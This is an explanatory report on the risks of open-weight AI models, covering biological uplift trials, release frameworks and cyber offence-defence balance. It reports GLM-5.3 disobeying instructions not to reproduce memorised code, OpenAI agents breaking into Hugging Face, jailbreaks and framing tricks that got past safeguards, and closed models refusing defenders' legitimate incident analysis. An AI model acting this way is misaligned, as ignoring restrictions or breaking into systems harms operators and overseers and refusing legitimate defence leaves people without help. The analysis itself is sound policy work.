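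A narrow model can also be dangerous if its subject is. Developers typically publish the weights of specialised biological models, including protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins in particular, and that the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. Viral sequences are easier to label than dangerous sentences on the internet, which makes these models good candidates for data filtering.

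### Following copies after release

When developers can no longer see who uses a model, the platforms that host it are the best remaining place to find out. Tse and colleagues propose moving customer checks and monitoring to these platforms. They also suggest that developers study abuse of the models they host themselves, since people who downloaded the weights may be attempting the same kinds of abuse.

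A platform first has to recognise an altered model. Researchers have developed hidden marks for model weights and statistical methods for inferring which model another was derived from. Ordinary changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, can erase many of the marks. Tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with existing methods would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues. People also upload new models every day. Restrictions on use tend to get lost when somebody uploads a modified copy.

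Developers could keep more control by encrypting the weights or tying them to approved hardware. Users would then need permission to run the model, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Methods for running models in encrypted form can currently handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model.

### What developers should do, and what they have tried

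Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems and ask developers to publish their safety methods and test results along with their weights. Until these problems are solved, Tse and colleagues offer a framework that sorts models into three zones. Under it, a developer may publish a green model openly, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

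To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society could absorb. Under the framework, the developer also needs to test deliberately altered versions of the model. The framework sets stricter limits for open-weight models, so a capability acceptable behind a monitored interface may be too dangerous to publish. Because the zone depends partly on society's defences, a model in the red zone today could move to yellow once hospitals and software companies are better prepared.

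The framework gives no formula for combining these judgements and allows for developers reaching different conclusions about the same model. A company that wants to publish a model of doubtful safety could therefore put it in a safer zone.

Developers have tried few of the recommended measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. The table also covers what Moonshot and Z.ai did in 2026. Some developers may have taken precautions they did not describe.

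| Measure | What developers reported |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | Six of the ten families, usually in a paragraph or less; Moonshot for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 |
| Training against tampering | None of the ten |
| Testing deliberately altered versions | OpenAI, for gpt-oss |
| Staged release | None of the ten; Z.ai for GLM-5.3 in 2026 |
| Marking or tracing copies | None of the ten |

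O'Brien thinks open-weight developers are only now starting to invest in filtering, the simplest of these measures, and have neglected the harder research. Their incentives are weak because they pay for safer training and may end up with a less useful model, while most of the benefit goes to people who avoid an attack without knowing it.

Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. No safeguard built into the weights yet provides that evidence for a model with seriously dangerous abilities. Under such a rule, the decision to release would have to depend on what the model can do after an attacker has altered it and how well the likely targets of misuse can defend themselves.

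## How much AI adds to a would-be biological attacker's ability

Advocates of restricting access cite biology more than any other field, because a biological attack could do vast damage before anyone had a defence. Their case also needs evidence that AI gives an attacker help that textbooks, search engines and colleagues would not. Researchers have measured this uplift with knowledge tests, planning exercises and, more recently, laboratory trials. In one study of computer-based tasks, people with AI were about four times as accurate as people without it. In the largest laboratory trial, people with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the main sequence of work.

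### Tests of what a model knows

The cheapest way to assess how much AI could help an attacker is to give a model and human experts the same questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, usually four to ten, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand attempts.

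Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The virologists could look things up but could not consult colleagues or AI. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists (METR, 2026).

A model that scores low on such a test is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The test also stops being informative once every new model passes it. By May 2025 Anthropic considered it saturated, since even the company's previous model had beaten the experts.

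In newer tests, models do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave eight leading models software tools and a set of practical design tasks, and compared their results with 175 hours of work by human experts. The models matched or beat the experts. In three laboratory experiments, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. This is stronger evidence than a quiz, but the researchers chose the task and supplied the robot and materials.

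### Plans and other work on paper

In a planning exercise, people plan a biological attack with or without help from AI, and specialists grade the plans. The early exercises, including the OpenAI and RAND studies of early 2024, found no significant benefit from AI and are now mostly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and its Claude 3 model also found no significant benefit.

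Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 gave a different result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Compared with the internet alone |
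|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but close enough that the company could not rule out a serious danger. No model could have reached the upper limit in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. The groups were also small and their scores varied widely, so the true ratio could be well above or below 2.53.

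Every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical mistake. If one is enough to make an attack fail, a plan that scores 63% may be no more dangerous than one that scores 25%, though it might be much easier to correct. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models for three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

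In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections, including extra measures to stop the model from helping with weapons and stronger security for its weights. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that Anthropic had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies also added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. The companies could not have taken this precaution after publishing the weights.

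Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a 2026 trial, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found the largest improvement. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with the models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

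Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the study provides little evidence of how much novices differ from one another. It does show that AI can make beginners much better at written biology tasks.

### Trials in real laboratories

The first laboratory studies were too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make a common bacterium produce a test protein. The results favoured the group with AI, but each group had only five people. A study by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence that AI helped.

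*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

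Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Nobody taught participants how to do them, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

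The trial was less informative than its size suggests because few people completed the main sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but they do not show that AI made no difference.

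The trial also did not require participants to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Each of these steps would make a real attack harder, and AI might help with some of them.

A large uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such outbreaks could also come from accidents, trained scientists or states, and help for novices would change those risks much less.

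### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

The people in Active Site's trial struggled even though they had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on a test. Part of the reason is that a test question already contains the relevant facts and asks for one specific judgement, while a novice with a failed experiment has to notice what matters, describe it, and then decide whether the answer makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability.

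Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows hand movements and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' conversations and notebooks. It examines a step in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the laboratory work. This step needed no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

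The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 began the laboratory work with a combination that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only these 29 raises the success rate at the manual stage from about 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, although the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

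Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If the models caused much of the failure in 2025, a repeat of the trial could show a much larger effect. It would also show whether people who now use AI every day benefit more from it than the participants did after four hours of training.

### Skill that instructions do not convey

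Some researchers think most attackers would be unable to make a weapon even with better advice, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this skill belongs to teams as well as individuals, and that a weapons programme fails if its members cannot learn from one another.

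The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme. When it moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant needed experienced staff from elsewhere as well as written instructions, and it still took years to get the process working.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this partly to a lack of relevant experience and partly to the cult's secrecy and rigid leadership, which made it hard for members to share problems or get outside help.

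Scientists at SecureBio reply that this argument groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates how long a beginner would need to learn each kind of skill.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
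| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which students and hobbyists commonly learn. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that existing models can guide a motivated person in developing a weapon.

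Active Site's results give each side some support. More than 60% of participants learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 completed the central sequence, even though the materials and equipment were provided. A person can learn the separate skills quickly and still fail to complete a long series of them.

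AI could also supply some of what Aum lacked. A secretive group that is afraid to consult an outside scientist can ask a model about every failed experiment, and if the model has open weights, no developer is monitoring the questions. This could matter more than any difference between the models' test scores, because the Soviet and Aum cases suggest that people need help most after the instructions have failed.

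Laboratory robots may eventually reduce the need for manual skill too. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system that uses AI and two robotic arms to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work. Such systems need expensive equipment, and a company that rents out an automated laboratory can check its customers and what they are making. For now, these systems probably help a well-funded institution more than someone working alone.

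Trained biologists may therefore be the more important group to study. They already have the manual skills that novices lack and can recognise bad advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let more people operate specialised biological design software and let experts test far more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic blocked them, but no law required it to. Los Alamos and Active Site recruited novices, so neither trial measured how much AI adds to a trained scientist's work.

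### What open-weight models can do

Developers can control who uses closed models, but open-weight models now do at least as well as human experts on the same written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, including models from China and from OpenAI.

| Test | Human comparison score | Beam | Best open-weight model |
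|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the human comparison score on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even an open-weight model built for programming scored about as well as experts on the virology and pathogen tests.

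The models that Active Site's participants used in 2025 were closed. Anyone can now download a model that probably knows about as much virology, although the scores are not strictly comparable because Reflection AI left out the questions with images. Restricting the next closed model cannot make that knowledge unavailable again, but it could still limit access to better troubleshooting, the ability to run long projects, or help for experts, which written tests measure poorly.

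Refusals offer little additional protection. Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced research questions, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. Many of these questions have legitimate uses, so a low rate is not alarming in itself. CAISI tested more sensitive biology questions and found that GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. CAISI measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. It tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, but an attacker could remove them.

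Reflection AI concluded that Beam posed only a limited biological risk because it did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Under this marginal-risk framework, the baseline rises as other open-weight models improve, so a model can score twice as high as experts and still pass. The company filtered personal data and sexual content out of the training text, but put off adding filters for specific dangers until future models.

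Hardly any developers of open-weight models have published trials with people. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a published trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, and none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Specialised biological tools are even harder to restrict. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. The survey covered 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

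### Restricting the model or the materials

An attacker with a good plan still needs physical materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

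Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker makes a workable plan, obtains the materials and completes the laboratory work. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 50% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The overall chance of success, P, is the product of the three, or 0.5%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 60%, P triples to 1.5%, even if AI adds nothing in the laboratory. Evidence that AI helps little in the laboratory is therefore not enough to dismiss its help with planning. If screening then cuts the chance of obtaining the materials from 50% to 5%, P falls to 0.15%, which is lower than it was without AI.

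Screening has to be consistent to have this effect. If each company independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who tries ten companies has a 65% chance of getting at least one order through. Requiring companies to report suspicious orders to one another would make repeated attempts much riskier. Gounder points to gaps in DNA screening and in the US rules on risky research.

The two kinds of restriction also affect different attackers.

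| Attacker | Restricting AI models | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Removes advice, unless an open-weight model is good enough | Blocks a step that is hard to replace |
| Organised group | Slows its planning and troubleshooting | Blocks it unless it finds a careless supplier or its own equipment |
| Insider at a laboratory | Has little effect on someone already trained | Has little effect on someone with approved access |
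| State | Has little effect, since it has its own experts | Has little effect, since it can make its own materials |

For a lone attacker, screening DNA orders is probably a stronger barrier today than restricting AI models, because capable open-weight models are already public but the attacker still has to obtain DNA. Screening does nothing against an attacker who already has access to a dangerous organism. Small machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory also weaken it, unless their makers build in similar checks. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that reaches a similar conclusion about lone attackers and adds that governments mostly have to deter state programmes because they cannot block them.

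Screening DNA orders burdens the customers who place them, while a ban on open-weight models would burden everyone who uses them, including hospitals and programmers with no connection to biology. If a government could adopt only one of these measures against lone attackers, screening would probably be the better choice.

However, AI may make screening less effective. Many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and a design tool could produce a sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different. In 2025 Anthropic found that its models could design sequences that were usable or sequences that would get past screening, but not sequences that were both. In *ABC-Bench*, the agents outscored the median expert on a related task. Restricting access to a new model for a time would let screening companies fix such weaknesses.

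## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access in cyber security

Defenders have more to gain from a powerful AI model in cyber security than in biology, because they can repair software much faster than they can develop a vaccine. But attackers can use the same model. The offence-defence balance describes which side a technology helps more when both have it. With the open-weight models of 2026, this balance depends on the defender. A company that searches its own software thoroughly and delivers repairs within days may gain more than its attackers, while a hospital with old software that nobody updates mostly becomes easier to attack.

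### When published knowledge helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research makes people safer, even though criminals could misuse it. Publication adds little danger if attackers would soon have discovered the same thing themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders if a good remedy exists and they can get it cheaply to everyone who needs it.

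Software flaws often meet these conditions, because attackers can find them independently, a fix usually removes the flaw completely, and many programs install fixes automatically. Mechanical locks are different. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, so landlords could do little with the information.

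When OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text, both supporters and critics of the decision borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these arguments may not apply to AI. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software patch can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

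Programmers can repair most of the software flaws that a hacking model finds, but it is harder to defend against a convincing message it writes to persuade an employee to give away a password.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded state team can already find flaws without help, and a complete beginner may not know what to do with one. Publishing a model's weights helps many criminals between these extremes, because they could never have afforded to train the model themselves. The zone also grows to include less skilled people as models do more of the work. Saxe describes criminals directing teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in and checking on them only occasionally.

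Developers often defend a release by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think developers should disregard that argument when deciding and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

AI makes it easier for both sides to search for flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's makers and users. In the model, the extra searching helps attackers at first and defenders later.

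Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share x of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, which for any one flaw has a probability of x(1 − x). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

P = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰⁰

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
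|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's fixes do little to stop the attacker. The defender has already fixed almost every flaw the attacker finds when both sides find nearly all of them. A better model that everyone can use helps both sides find more flaws, which moves them down the table. Defenders who start near the top, where both sides find few flaws, become much less safe, and they have to find well over 90% of their flaws before the danger falls noticeably.

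The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds 50, but the defender's 50 include 90% of the attacker's. The attacker then has 5 usable flaws, instead of the 25 expected if the discoveries were independent. This is a good reason to give defenders the model that attackers are using. If that model is open-weight, anyone can already get it.

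The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but any new version of a program may contain some. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Layers of protection also help. If an attacker has to break through two separate layers, each with 100 flaws, the 9.5% chance of success in the last row falls to 0.9%. But in the middle rows, the attacker is still almost certain to succeed.

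### Finding a flaw does not fix it

In this model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. Suppose that, before an attack, defenders repair only a share f of the flaws they find. The chance that the attacker can use a given flaw is then x(1 − fx). The next table assumes that both sides find 99.9% of the flaws, the safest case in the table above for a defender who searches hard.

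| Share of discovered flaws that defenders repair in time | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 18% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. By early November 2026, maintainers were known to have fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them since it began Project Glasswing. At that rate of repair, moving both sides from finding half of the flaws to finding 99.9% would raise the number attackers can use from 47 to 88 in every 100. The real position is better for defenders, because many of the reports are recent and attackers have not found all the same flaws. But the calculation shows why the capacity to repair flaws matters more than the capacity to find them.

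Some defenders do not search for flaws at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If an attacker finds 99.9% of a company's flaws and the company finds 1%, the attacker can use about 99% of them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why organisations fall behind on updates. For example, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with the old version. They contrast these systems with Google's Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates.

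The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding flaws can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably, since attackers can use them too. Repairing flaws faster carries much less of this risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours.

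### What attackers can do with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what happens when everyone has a model that is very good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) presents Anthropic's analysis of the model. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance.

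Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model reached a similar result on this test in under five months, but the best closed models had improved by then. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Defenders with vetted access to Mythos 5 therefore had a much stronger tool than attackers with GLM-5.3.

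In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This weakness matters mainly when people use a hosted copy, since anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the refusals.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

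*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In the successful attacks, it moved from one compromised program to other machines on a simulated network and repaired its own tools when they failed.

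Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed. That would help much less with a flaw that was already in the original, so such tests may exaggerate a model's ability to find unknown flaws. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

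GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Such failures to follow instructions may be a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A company that lets the model work on its own network could be harmed if the model ignores a restriction, while a criminal mostly risks other people's computers.

### Attacks built from published repairs

Attackers can learn about a software flaw from its repair. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive the new version, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. The time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users is called the patch gap.

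Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in the Firefox browser. The model compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and none of the model's providers, including Z.ai, blocked it.

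Similar attempts on Chrome failed, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. They do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The Firefox work also cost more than $1,000 suggests. The whole project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic copy of the browser's environment to attack. The first attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation, but others could reuse it if the attacker shared or sold it.

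Such attacks were already possible with closed models. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the source code for Windows, but this did not stop the model from learning what a patch had changed.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, so either that search missed the flaw or programmers added it later. Even Mozilla, a well-equipped defender, had not reached the safe end of the first table. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make future attacks of this kind harder.

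If a fix becomes public seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from it, users are exposed for five days. Delivering the fix within two days of publication would remove the danger from this attacker, but one who needed 12 hours could still attack users for a day and a half. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them.

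The patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, complicates programmes such as Project Glasswing. When a company uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw, an attacker with a weaker, open-weight model can study the fix to learn how to exploit users who have not installed it. The fix protects users who install it, but those who update late may be in more danger than before.

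An exploit is also only one part of an attack. A criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page, steal something valuable and avoid detection. But Anthropic notes that a shortage of experts has historically limited exploit building more than any other step. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

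In the clearest case of a defender benefiting from open weights, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, after closed models had refused to help.

Someone investigating a break-in has to ask about the same malicious code and methods as someone planning one, so a safety filter may not be able to tell them apart. If a filter blocked 90% of attackers and 10% of defenders, and there were 1,000 defenders for every attacker, it would turn away about 110 defenders for each attacker it blocked. Developers might accept turning away that many legitimate users to prevent a pandemic, but this is harder to justify when those users are trying to stop an attack in progress.

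Attackers can also sometimes get past a filter that turns defenders away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, and discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that bypass safeguards for many kinds of request. The developers of these closed models can at least fix the weaknesses once they know about them.

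Vetted access might also have solved Hugging Face's problem, because the company could have used a model with fewer restrictions if it had registered with a closed developer beforehand. The incident is therefore strong evidence that defenders need capable models, but weaker evidence that those models must have open weights. Open weights still help organisations that no developer has vetted, or that lose access because of a government order.

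Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated. Defenders can share what they learn from an attack, but each organisation still has to apply it to its own computers, and attackers can change their methods.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. The company recommends limiting agents to certain actions and requiring a person's approval for some of them. These restrictions would limit the damage from a model that ignores instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests, but they would also slow down defenders, while attackers have no such reason to wait for approval.

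### The October 2026 wave

In late October 2026, people began calling a wave of serious software flaws and reported attacks "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) connects the debate about it to AI-assisted searches for flaws. The flaws included PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) adds that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

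A disclosure, unlike an attack, means that somebody has found a flaw and made it public, often together with a repair, so a sharp rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are searching harder. Lambert thinks this explains much of the rise, and he expects the number of disclosures to keep climbing for a long time before it levels off. Because of the patch gap, however, each disclosure also gives attackers an opportunity.

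The warnings continued in November, when Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). In the same week, European and American agencies issued advice after attacks on refrigeration systems. Whitehouse drew the fairly old-fashioned lesson that organisations should connect fewer devices directly to the internet. More than 10,000 refrigeration units worldwide were exposed in this way.

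### Which models the attackers used

Lambert's account links none of the October incidents to a particular AI model. The known cases from 2026 involve both closed and open systems.

| Incident | AI involved | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies by a man in Addis Ababa | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Closed, through a public interface |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI models under evaluation | Closed, inside the developer |
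| Attack on Taiwan's government | Open-source AI agents, according to the security company Dream | Open |
| PHP2Shell and GitLab flaws | None identified | Unknown |
| Suspected theft at Binance | None identified | Unknown |
| Attacks on refrigeration systems | None identified | Unknown |

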